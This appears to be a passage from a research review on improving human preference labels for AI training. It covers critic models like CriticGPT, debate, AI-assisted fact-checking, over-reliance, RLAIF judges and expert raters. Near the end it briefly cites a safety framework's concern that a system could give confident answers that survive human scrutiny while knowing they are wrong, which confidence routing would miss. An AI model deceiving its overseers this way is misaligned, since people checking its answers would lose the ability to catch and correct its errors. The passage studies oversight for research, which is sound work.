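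Measuring completeness and false claims separately shows the benefit of adding a human reviewer to CriticGPT. Contractors assisted by CriticGPT wrote substantially more complete critiques than unassisted contractors, and about as complete as CriticGPT's own. They made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone, but more than unassisted contractors. At a given level of completeness, assisted contractors made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone at any setting.

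OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), says that people with CriticGPT's help outperform those without it 60% of the time. This figure is how often a second trainer preferred the assisted critique. It does not measure how often assisted trainers choose the better of two answers. The announcement also acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing a problem the critic invented.

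### Answers already rated "flawless"

McAleese and colleagues also tested CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, mostly non-code tasks, that a first contractor had rated "flawless". CriticGPT wrote one critique of each answer, and if the critique identified a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these reviews, the contractor reported that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

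The two figures come from different sets of answers, so the 18-point difference doesn't estimate how much critiques improve accuracy. The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, while McAleese and colleagues describe the other set simply as answers that one contractor had rated flawless.

A hypothetical case shows how much this selection could matter. Suppose 1,000 answers are rated "flawless", and a second rater working without help would downgrade 60 of them, or 6%. The critic flags 250 answers, including all 60. If raters review only the flagged answers, without seeing the critiques, they downgrade 60 of 250, or 24%. The critiques have not improved anyone's judgment, so the whole increase comes from choosing which answers to review again.

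Critiques would still be useful for choosing which answers to review. McAleese and colleagues found that reviewing the answers with the highest-scoring critiques first increased the chance of catching a problem and reduced the share of invented problems. To measure how critiques affect raters' judgment, researchers would have to randomly assign flagged answers to raters with and without the critique. They would also need reference labels to tell correct downgrades from mistaken ones.

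### Choosing between two answers

A longer list of flaws improves a preference label only if it leads the rater to switch from the worse answer to the better one. Suppose summary A gives the wrong date for an event and summary B is slightly wordy. A rater who notices the wrong date prefers B. If critiques then add three minor complaints about each summary, a rater who weighs the complaints by severity still prefers B, but one who only counts them might switch to A.

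In Saunders and colleagues' early experiment on such comparisons, human-written critiques made raters significantly more accurate, but the gain from model-written critiques was too small to distinguish from noise. In a separate evaluation, labelers found the model's critiques helpful substantially less often than human ones, which may explain the difference. Critiques can therefore improve preference labels if they are good enough. Raters also compared answers faster with assistance.

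The comparison result deserves at least as much weight as the 50% increase in flaws found, because reward models learn from comparisons. Saunders and colleagues moved to listing flaws partly because they expected an effect to be easiest to measure on that task. The comparison experiment was too small to rule out a useful gain, and its reference labels came from unassisted panels, which can hide a gain, so it does not show that model-written critiques fail.

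McAleese and colleagues also found no significant benefit when they tested critiques on pairs of competition programs. They used an early critic without the search and showed raters one critique of each program. Better critics might have helped, but neither direct test of pairwise accuracy confirmed a gain.

Neither team compared policies trained on labels collected with critiques to policies trained on labels collected without them. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal evaluation would run RLHF both ways and compare the code that the final policies write. Because of the cost, they instead assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy. They note that it might not, because critics can remove some human biases but may introduce others, and biases that are consistent across the labels may degrade the result of RLHF.

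When CriticGPT reviewed the "/safedir" function, it identified the real security flaw but also criticized the code for opening files only for reading, although the user had not asked for a function that could write to them. If raters regularly accepted such complaints, their labels would favor code with options nobody requested. A reward model could learn this preference and pass it on to the policy.

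### Debate with human judges

A rater who reads a critique usually sees only one side of the argument. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and respond to each other before a judge decides, so one system can rebut the other's false criticisms. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier experiments had mixed results. Short debates did not help people answer hard questions about stories, but longer debates worked better than advice from a single system when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not.

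Carro and colleagues tested whether debate corrects beliefs people already hold. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. Participants recruited online chose a statement and rated their confidence, then read one debate and chose again. The team selected participants so that about half started with a false belief about the general topic. They collected 507 human judgments across all conditions.

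In the basic debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which was statistically significant. In another condition, a single AI adviser argued for one statement, which was false in half of the sessions. Accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain. The adviser differs from a critic because it had to defend an assigned position whether or not it was true. But Saunders and colleagues' critic also had to critique every answer, even a perfect one, and no second model challenged what it wrote.

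The size of the gain from debate is uncertain. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 68% for accuracy after the debate, so these participants may not have done better than guessing. They also started below 50%, and some might have improved simply by answering again. This explanation is less likely to account for the whole gain because another group rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading a debate, although that increase was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Discussing the question together afterwards did not improve the second group's accuracy.

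The results on confidence and voting may be more useful for collecting labels. Participants who had read a debate on the question they answered were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 75.0% of the time when they gave a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6% of judgments met that threshold. When Carro and colleagues combined participants' answers in a confidence-weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. A developer could therefore get fewer but more accurate labels by discarding uncertain ones or by paying several people to judge each pair.

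Results for AI judges were mixed, and the paper's title is broader than the evidence. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (not a significant change) and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the larger models already knew many of the answers, so they had less room to improve than the human participants. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that people use debates better than AI judges with the same starting accuracy.

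Carro and colleagues did not train a reward model or policy. They used pairs of short statements, with exactly one true statement in each pair, and no subject experts had verified the statements. Preference labelling often involves two long answers that are each partly right, so debaters would have to argue about which errors matter more.

### Critics in production

In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI said it was beginning to integrate models like CriticGPT into its RLHF labelling. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a later OpenAI system that comments on proposed code changes for the developers who wrote or requested them, rather than for raters. They say that CriticGPT's methods influenced the work, but that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". The new system can search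 the whole codebase and run code, which CriticGPT could not do. With these abilities, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms.

Trębacz and colleagues accept that the reviewer will miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. They express the value of a comment as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves a developer 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. On average, a comment with a 60% chance of being correct saves 18 minutes, and one with a 25% chance loses 10. The same calculation applies to raters, whose time for each comparison is limited. Automated checks used only in training can be more sensitive, and Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms there to catch more errors.

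By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external code changes a day. Within OpenAI, developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. Trębacz and colleagues also saw fewer cases in which accepted code later needed a bug fix, but they give no figures or comparison group. These results suggest that developers find the comments useful. They do not measure label accuracy, since a developer may act on a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one. They also do not compare policies trained on assisted and unassisted labels.

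Experience with the reviewer also suggests that a named flaw can be hard to check. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk on the same system, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to judge whether a comment was correct when the code was not their own. Several times, she first thought a comment on her own code was wrong and learned that it was right only after about an hour of investigation. A rater with a few minutes for each comparison would probably have rejected those comments. People can also trust the reviewer too much. Trębacz reported that developers were starting to rely on it to verify their code and might assume that code it approved was safe to deploy.

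## Over-reliance on AI help and dividing the rating work

A rater over-relies on an AI assistant by accepting its wrong judgments, and under-relies on it by rejecting its correct ones. When choosing between two options, a rater who did neither would always be right. Real raters do both, so a person working with an AI can be less accurate than the AI alone, and sometimes less accurate than the same person without help.

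Suppose the assistant is right on a share a of the items. The assisted rater is right on a share r of those items, and on a share w of the items where the assistant is wrong. Then

team accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × w

The team beats the assistant only if the errors that the rater corrects, (1 − a) × w, outnumber the correct judgments that the rater rejects, a × (1 − r). An assistant that is right on 88 of 100 items makes 12 errors. A rater who corrects half of them gains six items, but rejecting six of the 88 correct judgments, or about 7%, cancels that gain. To beat the unaided rater as well, the team must gain more from correct advice on the 88 items than it loses to wrong advice on the 12. The rater and the assistant must also make different mistakes, because a rater who would have got the same 12 items wrong alone is unlikely to correct any of them.

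### Routing by confidence

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried combining people with an AI rater in two ways, by dividing the items between them and by showing people the AI's work. The task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users was accurate.

Their AI rater was Gemini 1.5 Pro, fine-tuned on fact-checks written by people. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained whether each claim was accurate and gave a verdict on the sentence. The researchers sampled it 50 times per sentence, discarded outputs in the wrong format and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining outputs that gave that verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 outputs gave "accurate", the confidence was 61%.

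The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual human raters and 80.6% for their majority vote. (The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote, which is still below the AI.) But when the AI's confidence was low, its accuracy fell much further than the human raters' did, so Jain and colleagues kept its verdict only where its confidence was above 62% and used the human vote for the other 280 sentences. The following table shows the result, with the figures for the 1,638 high-confidence sentences calculated from the reported ones.

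| Who rates | 280 low-confidence sentences | 1,638 other sentences | All sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 60.5% | 92.4% | 87.7% |
| Human majority only | 71.3% | 82.2% | 80.6% |
| Humans on the 280, AI on the rest | 71.3% | 92.4% | 89.3% |

Routing gained only 1.6 points overall because it changed the rater for only 15% of the sentences. Routing needs a confidence score that tracks accuracy and a set of items on which people are better than the AI. If either is missing, sending items to people would lower accuracy.

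Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, which tends to exaggerate it. The gain is less likely to be an accident of that choice because a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone, and the 62% threshold worked again when they later collected new human ratings. However, those ratings covered the same sentences and the same AI verdicts, so they have not tested the rule on new sentences.

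### Showing evidence or showing verdicts

Jain and colleagues also tested whether the AI could help people on the 280 sentences, where it was less accurate than they were. They divided raters into ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. The table compares three of the groups by the accuracy of individual raters, which is why the unaided figure is lower than the majority vote's 71.3%.

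| What raters saw | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy, not reported directly. Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict together helped them most when the AI was right and harmed them most when it was wrong. The two effects nearly cancelled out, and the overall gain was not significant. Neither adding a confidence score to this display nor warning raters on screen that the output could be misleading prevented the over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw only a verdict and a confidence score also did significantly worse than unaided raters, while a verdict alone had no significant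 effect.

Search results with quotations were the only help that significantly raised overall accuracy. They improved raters' judgments when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong, possibly because the AI can find a relevant passage but draw the wrong conclusion from it, and a rater who sees only the passage can still draw the right one. Selecting quotations seems to matter, because raters who saw the search results without the quotations scored 68.7%, about the same as with no help, and spent the longest on each sentence.

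The researchers also tried a one-turn debate over each sentence. Raters scored 64.9% and did not over-rely on the debate, but they did not benefit from it either. They had twice as much text to read as raters in any other group and may have ignored the debate.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), found a similar contrast between evidence and explanations. Eighty people checked claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Explanations from ChatGPT raised accuracy from 59% to 74%, and passages from Wikipedia raised it to 73%. When the explanation was right, people who read it scored 87%, compared with 79% for those who read the passages and 61% for those who had neither. When it was wrong, people who read it scored 35%, compared with 54% for those who read the passages and 49% for those who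 had neither. Explanations saved time, taking about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. Showing arguments for both sides, or adding the passages to the explanation, reduced over-reliance, but neither made people more accurate than the passages alone did.

### One assistant on two kinds of items

A hypothetical example shows how an average can hide the harm. A rater judges 100 easy items and 100 hard ones. Working alone, the rater is right on 75 easy items and 70 hard ones, while the assistant is right on 90 easy items and 50 hard ones. When shown the assistant's verdicts, the rater accepts 90% of the correct ones and rejects 40% of the wrong ones.

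- On the easy items, the assisted rater is right on 81 of the 90 with a correct verdict and 4 of the other 10. The total of 85 is ten more than without help.
- On the hard items, the assisted rater is right on 45 of the 50 with a correct verdict and 20 of the other 50. The total of 65 is five fewer than without help.

Over all 200 items, the assisted rater gets 150 right, compared with 145 for the unaided rater and 140 for the assistant alone. Giving the easy items to the assistant and the hard ones to the unaided rater would produce 160 correct labels. This split does better because the assistant's verdicts make the rater less accurate on the hard items, and the assisted rater is less accurate than the assistant alone on the easy ones.

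A similar calculation is possible with the figures from Jain and colleagues. If raters stayed as accurate as in the table above, both when the AI's verdict is right and when it is wrong, they would do better with its reasoning and verdicts than with quotations alone only where the AI is right more than about 74% of the time. Above about 76%, the AI alone would be more accurate than a rater who sees its verdicts. Raters' accuracy would change with the difficulty of the sentences, so these exact thresholds are unreliable. Still, showing the AI's verdict to a rater may be the best option for only a few items.

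### What happens as raters gain practice

The comparison of the ten groups had too few ratings per sentence for a majority vote, so Jain and colleagues ran another round, giving raters search results and quotations. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for routing to unaided raters.

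Part of that two-point difference probably comes from practice. The 89.3% is based on first-round ratings, while the assisted round was open to everyone who had already taken part. In a final round with practised raters, individuals without help were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 low-confidence sentences they scored 74.1%, better than the less practised raters had done with quotations. Routing to a majority of these unaided raters gave 90.3% overall. Showing them search results and quotations made almost no difference, giving 90.5%. These totals are not strictly comparable with the 91.3%, because the final round had fewer ratings per sentence.

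The more leading help had become harmful for practised raters. Those who saw the AI's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, scored 70.0% on the low-confidence sentences, about four points below those without help. A likely reason is that practised raters already judge more sentences correctly, so the AI's correct verdicts help them less and its wrong verdicts can mislead them more often. A developer who tests an assistant on new raters and then keeps it for a year could therefore end up with worse labels than with no assistant.

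Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. Raters who saw reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them. Unaided raters with the bonus did better on sentences that the AI had got wrong (67.1% against 61.4%), though not significantly better overall.

### Other human-AI teams

A large review suggests that a person and an AI working together often do worse than the better of the two would alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations. On average, the teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the person and the AI was better alone (g = −0.23).

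The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the team beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI did, the team did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). Both outcomes occurred in one of the reviewed experiments, which used the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on both tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the team scored 69%, below the AI. On photographs of birds, people alone scored 81% and the team scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

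This pattern fits the results on fact-checking. The AI did better than the raters over the full set of sentences, and no form of help brought them up to its level. Routing picked out the sentences on which people did better, and the right kind of help could improve the results on those. But the review has little direct evidence on dividing up work. Only three of its experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and the AI in advance, and their average gain over whichever of the two did better alone (g = 0.22) was not significant.

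Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference across the reviewed experiments. They may still have affected raters, since a gain on items where the AI was right could cancel a loss on items where it was wrong, as it did for Jain and colleagues. In tasks that involved choosing among fixed options, as preference labelling does, people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.27). The results varied widely between experiments, all of which predate current models. If AI raters have since improved more than people have, the AI is now the better of the two more often.

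### Anchoring on suggested labels

In many annotation projects, a model proposes a label and a person confirms or changes it. The person may anchor on the proposal, staying close to the first answer they see. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label the themes of quotes from community conversations, some of them with suggestions from GPT-4. In one collection of quotes, a majority of five unaided annotators chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 proposed. When annotators saw the suggestions, the share rose to 81–87%, depending on how the screen presented them. Annotators who saw suggestions worked no faster but felt more confident.

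Several themes could reasonably apply to a quote, so the experiment can't show whether the labels became better or worse. It does show that GPT-4's suggestions raised its own score solely by changing the labels it was measured against. GPT-4 had an average F1 score of 0.47 against the unaided majority, where 1 means that it neither missed a label nor added a wrong one. The same model scored 0.79 against people who had seen its suggestions.

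Where a correct answer exists, how often people catch an AI's errors depends heavily on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly read from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and planted the errors. People caught 82% of misspelled numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counted as a valid figure. Hard conceptual errors are therefore heavily over-represented among those that reviewers miss.

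Beck and colleagues also found that people with a more favorable view of AI accepted more wrong suggestions. Reviewers who were asked to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right, so accuracy changed little. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of reviewers had no clear effect.

People still reject some suggestions despite anchoring. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), two groups of annotators given good suggestions accepted around 70% of them in both rounds of the study, with no sign of growing less critical. A stable acceptance rate is weak evidence of good judgment, though, because it does not show whether the annotators rejected the incorrect suggestions.

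A simple precaution is to let people judge first. For *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a dataset on what texts reveal about their speakers, annotators saw the model's labels only after recording their own, and an expert then reviewed a set of cases chosen for disagreement. The annotators had rarely applied a wrong label, but for most labels they had missed around half of the cases in this set. Because of how the set was chosen, it overstates how much they missed overall. With this procedure, the model's labels can reveal omissions without influencing the first judgment.

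### Critiques as a leading form of help

A critique argues for a conclusion, so it is more like the reasoning and verdicts in these experiments than the quotations. A rater who trusts critiques too much will mark down good answers. The AI rater could err in either direction, by defending a false sentence or rejecting a true one, but when a critic looks only for flaws, its false critiques always count against the answer. When raters compare two answers, the one that receives more false critiques will lose more often than it should.

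Jain and colleagues did not test critiques of whole answers, so the comparison is an inference. It is consistent with the CriticGPT results, in which people working with the model removed some of its false claims but still made more false claims than reviewers working alone. The comparison also suggests how to make critiques safer. For the function that should open only files inside "/safedir", a critic could supply the path "/safedir2/passwords" and a record of the function opening it, which the rater can check without trusting the critic's conclusion. A critic may have no comparable evidence for a complaint about tone or a weak argument, so raters could instead record a preference before they read the critique. None of the experiments above tested these changes on preference labels.

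Routing comparisons by an AI judge's confidence is another option, but only as long as people remain better at some identifiable part of the work. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that AI may exceed human abilities, and it does not rely purely on human overseers for sufficiently powerful systems. One failure it aims to prevent is a system giving confident answers that withstand human scrutiny, even though the system has information showing they are wrong. Routing by confidence would not send such answers to a person.

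Nobody trained a reward model on the labels from the fact-checking study. Jain and colleagues built only one reward model, which selected which of the AI's outputs to display, and they trained it on other raters' preferences. Each label in the study covers a single sentence rather than a choice between two answers. The study therefore found that the accuracy of factual ratings rose from 87.7% to 91.3%, but it did not measure the effect on a reward model or a policy. At 91.3%, about 167 of the 1,918 labels are still wrong, and about 125 of those are confident AI verdicts that the routing rule never sends to a person.

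## AI-generated labels and expert raters

An AI judge can also replace the human rater. Training a policy on the judge's preferences is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The method dates from Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022. They trained a reward model on a mixture of human and AI labels, but did not test whether the AI labels were as good as the human ones. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google made that comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), and estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

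Developers can also pay more per label to hire specialists. Whether the labels come from AI or specialists, it is hard to isolate the effect of changing the labeller, because the instructions, tools and filtering of the labels usually change too.

### How an AI judge produces a label

Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model that they had not fine-tuned for judging. Their full procedure for one pair was:

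1. The prompt describes the task and presents the text and two candidate answers, numbered 1 and 2. It may also include a few examples that are already labelled.
2. The judge writes out its reasoning about which answer is better.
3. The researchers add this reasoning to the prompt, ask for the preferred answer, and record the probabilities that the model assigns to "1" and "2" as its next word.
4. They repeat the process with the answers in the opposite order and average the two results.

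The average is a soft label, a probability instead of a choice. Suppose the judge gives answer A 80% when A comes first and 50% when it comes second. The soft label is 65%, and the reward model's loss on the pair becomes

loss = −0.65 × log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − 0.35 × log σ(r(B) − r(A))

This loss is lowest when the reward model also gives A a 65% chance of winning, which means A's score is about 0.62 higher than the other response's. A hard label for A would keep pushing the two scores further apart.

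Reversing the order matters because a response's position affects the judge's choice. The largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so in 56%. In *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), three newer open-weight judges still reversed their preference on 24% to 45% of items when the order changed. Output format can matter even more. One of these judges repeated its earlier verdict on only 47% of 500 items when it had to answer with a bare symbol instead of a structured record.

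### AI labels compared with human labels

Lee and colleagues measured all three links: labels, reward models and policies. Human evaluators judged the policies.

| | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels that match human labels | 78.0% | 69.1% | 72.1% |
| Reward-model accuracy, human labels | 79.3% | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| Reward-model accuracy, AI labels | 74.2% | 67.8% | 69.7% |
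| Policy result, human labels | 73% wins | 64% wins | 76% harmless |
| Policy result, AI labels | 71% wins | 63% wins | 88% harmless |

The win rates compare each policy with the starting policy, which was harmless 64% of the time. In direct comparisons, evaluators chose the policy trained on AI labels over the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. The policies trained on AI labels were as good on these two tasks and better on the third, although their reward models were less accurate on all three. Part of that accuracy gap arises because the test labels came from the same source as the human training labels.

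Lee and colleagues measured the 78% agreement on summaries only on pairs where the human rater had been very confident. Those pairs are presumably easier, so the figure is probably not directly comparable to the 73–77% agreement between people on the same dataset.

Much less accurate labels did surprisingly little harm to the trained policy. Using the smallest PaLM 2 model as the labeller instead of the large one lowered agreement with human labels on summaries from 78.0% to 62.7%, and reward-model accuracy from 74.2% to 66.4%. The policy still beat its starting point 68% of the time, compared with 71% with the large labeller, and the difference was not statistically significant. Win rate against a weak opponent may be too coarse a measure to show the loss.

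In another experiment, however, labels from a better prompt, which matched human labels 78.0% of the time instead of 76.1%, led to a policy with a significantly higher win rate. Yet the reward model trained on the better labels was less accurate, at 74.2% against 77.9%. Lee and colleagues compared only two policies here and call for more rigorous experiments before anyone draws a conclusion.

The judge can also supply the reward directly. For each answer, it assigns a probability to every rating from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average rating weighted by these probabilities. In summarization, evaluators preferred the policy trained this way 60% of the time over one trained with a reward model fit to the same judge's labels. Direct scoring avoids a reward model that becomes outdated as the policy changes, but it also rewards the policy for exploiting the judge's errors.

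### Checking AI labels against other models

Lambert describes how developers have expanded their use of AI judges from replacing human preference labels to evaluating finished models and scoring answers against written rubrics during training. When developers still build preference data with AI labels, they often check one judge against others.

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) built preference pairs from one open-weight model's annotations of 2,400 answers. Three other models then annotated the same answers. With their annotations, 91.7% of the pairs kept the same winner and 1.2% reversed.

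Agreement varied more across the separate criteria. The judges agreed on 84.3% of verdicts on whether an answer was faithful to its sources, but they would have agreed on 74.7% by chance. Kappa corrects for this by dividing the gain over chance by the largest possible gain: (84.3 − 74.7) / (100 − 74.7) = 0.38. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. For correctness, kappa was 0.77.

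Agreement between models can greatly overstate how reliable their labels are. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), people and models labelled the outcomes of 90 astronomy items. Two frontier models from different companies agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.60, about three times the kappa between the human raters. But the models agreed with the one expert among those raters only about as well as another person did.

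### Combining human and AI labels

Lee and colleagues found that training on both human and AI-generated labels for summaries worked no better than training on human labels alone. In *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), Miranda and colleagues proposed a more selective approach, which learns from data whether a human or an AI should label each pair. They also built MultiPref, a dataset in which ordinary crowdworkers and screened experts labelled the same comparisons.

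People can also label a small set and guide AI judges through a much larger one. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, did this with 40 million preference pairs, mostly gathered from public datasets. Each round of their first stage worked as follows:

1. A reward model trains on AI-labelled pairs, and the team tests it on human-labelled ones.
2. For each human-labelled pair that the reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, the system retrieves up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool.
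3. Several language models label the retrieved pairs. Their prompts include similar pairs with human labels as examples.

Eight rounds produced about a million pairs. A second stage checked the rest automatically, using the latest reward model, another trained only on human-verified labels, and further AI judging. About 26 million pairs remained. In a sample, people agreed with 86% of the labels the two reward models kept and 92% of those they reversed.

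Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the researchers, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total. They could use search engines and AI assistants but had to make the final judgment themselves, so the project's "human" labels are better described as assisted.

### Separating label quality from quantity

Liu and colleagues added 12 million unchecked pairs to their starting data, and the reward model did not improve on the original. With checked labels, 290,000 pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

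They also applied different checks to the same accumulating pool of pairs. The table gives the reward models' average benchmark scores.

| Treatment of the labels | After round 1 | After round 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels, unchecked | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by AI judges and a reward model, no human guidance | 71.5 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human labels and guidance | 74.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, with rejected pairs restored and their labels reversed | 77.0 | 83.0 |

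The first and last rows differ by 10.8 points, and almost the only change between them is the labels on the pairs. Filtering with human guidance gained 6.8 points with fewer pairs than the unchecked set. AI filtering alone gained only 2.0 points.

This seems to contradict Lee and colleagues' finding that AI labels worked as well as human ones, but the two studies had different starting points. AI judges had already produced many of the public labels that Liu and colleagues collected, so relabelling with similar models could add little. Liu and colleagues also suspect that their judges were not good enough, and stronger ones have appeared since.

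These ablations evaluate only the reward models. Liu and colleagues also trained policies. One based on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks with a new reward model, compared with 34.4 with the better of two older ones. But the new and old reward models differ in the amount of training data as well as in its labels, and none of the study's policy comparisons isolates the effect of human guidance.

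Selecting labels by confidence is a cheaper way to trade quantity for quality. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a model with 125 million parameters labelled the training data for a model ten times larger. On a measure based on a separate reward model, the larger model averaged 66.7% when trained on all of these labels, 70.0% when trained on the most confident 30%, and 65.7% when trained on human labels. The confident labels may be more accurate, but they may also belong to pairs that show the difference between good and bad answers more clearly.

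### Whether experts label differently

MultiPref allows an unusually direct comparison of crowdworkers and experts, because two of each labelled every one of its 10,461 pairs. Jha examined the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. The groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2%; the remaining differences involved ties. Across the full dataset, the two experts on a pair disagreed half the time.

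Jha had no independent reference labels, so the experts may have been more accurate than the crowd or may have had different preferences. The choice of group affects how good an AI judge looks. All three of Jha's judges agreed more with the crowd than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Jha expects the difference between groups to carry over to reward models and routing systems trained on such labels, but did not test either.

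Evidence from individual fields is thin, and much of it compares experts with AI judges instead of general raters:

- **Science.** In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. An AI judge matched an individual expert's choice 68% of the time, while two experts matched each other 58% of the time. With only ten pairs, the 95% interval for the judge runs from 54% to 80%.
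- **Medicine.** *What Users Cannot See* (2026) concerns emotional support, which is only a neighbor of medical advice. Two clinically trained experts rated 60 items on three qualities, with kappas of 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40. Lay raters' averages matched the experts' averages with kappas of 0.53, 0.51 and 0.41. AI judges reached 0.63 to 0.72, helped by the fact that an average of two experts is a steadier target than one.
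- **Law.** In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and 26 models graded Thai bar-exam essays. All of them agreed on 12 of the 15 gradings. On the other three, one examiner differed from the other two, and 22 of the models sided with the majority. AI labels would have hidden a real disagreement between experts.

None of these studies trained a reward model or a policy on the competing labels. They also leave open whether doctors judge medical answers more accurately than general raters, because none had both groups choose between the same answers under the same conditions and then checked their choices against an independent reference.

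### Specialist raters and filtered labels in HelpSteer

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets show how developers recruit specialists and clean up their labels. For the earlier dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had three to five people compare each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They averaged the three ratings closest to each other, and dropped pairs if those three were more than two points apart or their average rounded to zero.

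Filtering accounts for much of the final agreement. Weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.489 for the raw ratings, 0.843 after the first two steps and 0.878 at the end. The filter removes some careless ratings, but it can also remove the best one. Suppose four people compare two programs and give ratings of 1, 1, 2 and −3, where positive ratings favor the second program, and only the last person noticed that the second program deletes a file. The filter discards the −3, leaving a label that slightly favors the second program.

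The 7,118 remaining pairs helped train a reward model that scored 94.1% on the benchmark RewardBench, the highest of more than 140 reward models at the time. A policy trained with this reward model scored 85.0 on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests. The work covers the labels, the reward model and the policy, but not the effect of choosing different raters.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to more than 40,000 pairs and over 6,400 annotators. Raters of science and engineering answers needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed software engineering experience. They could search the web but not use AI tools. After filtering, weighted kappa was about 0.90 for general, science and code pairs alike.

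Reward models trained on one subset at a time give the nearest thing to a test of expertise in code:

| Training labels | Pairs in subset | RM-Bench, code | JudgeBench, coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| General raters, general prompts | 18,638 | 63.1% | 59.5% |
| Science graduates, science prompts | 4,918 | 68.5% | 66.7% |
| Software engineers, code prompts | 8,857 | 65.5% | 54.8% |

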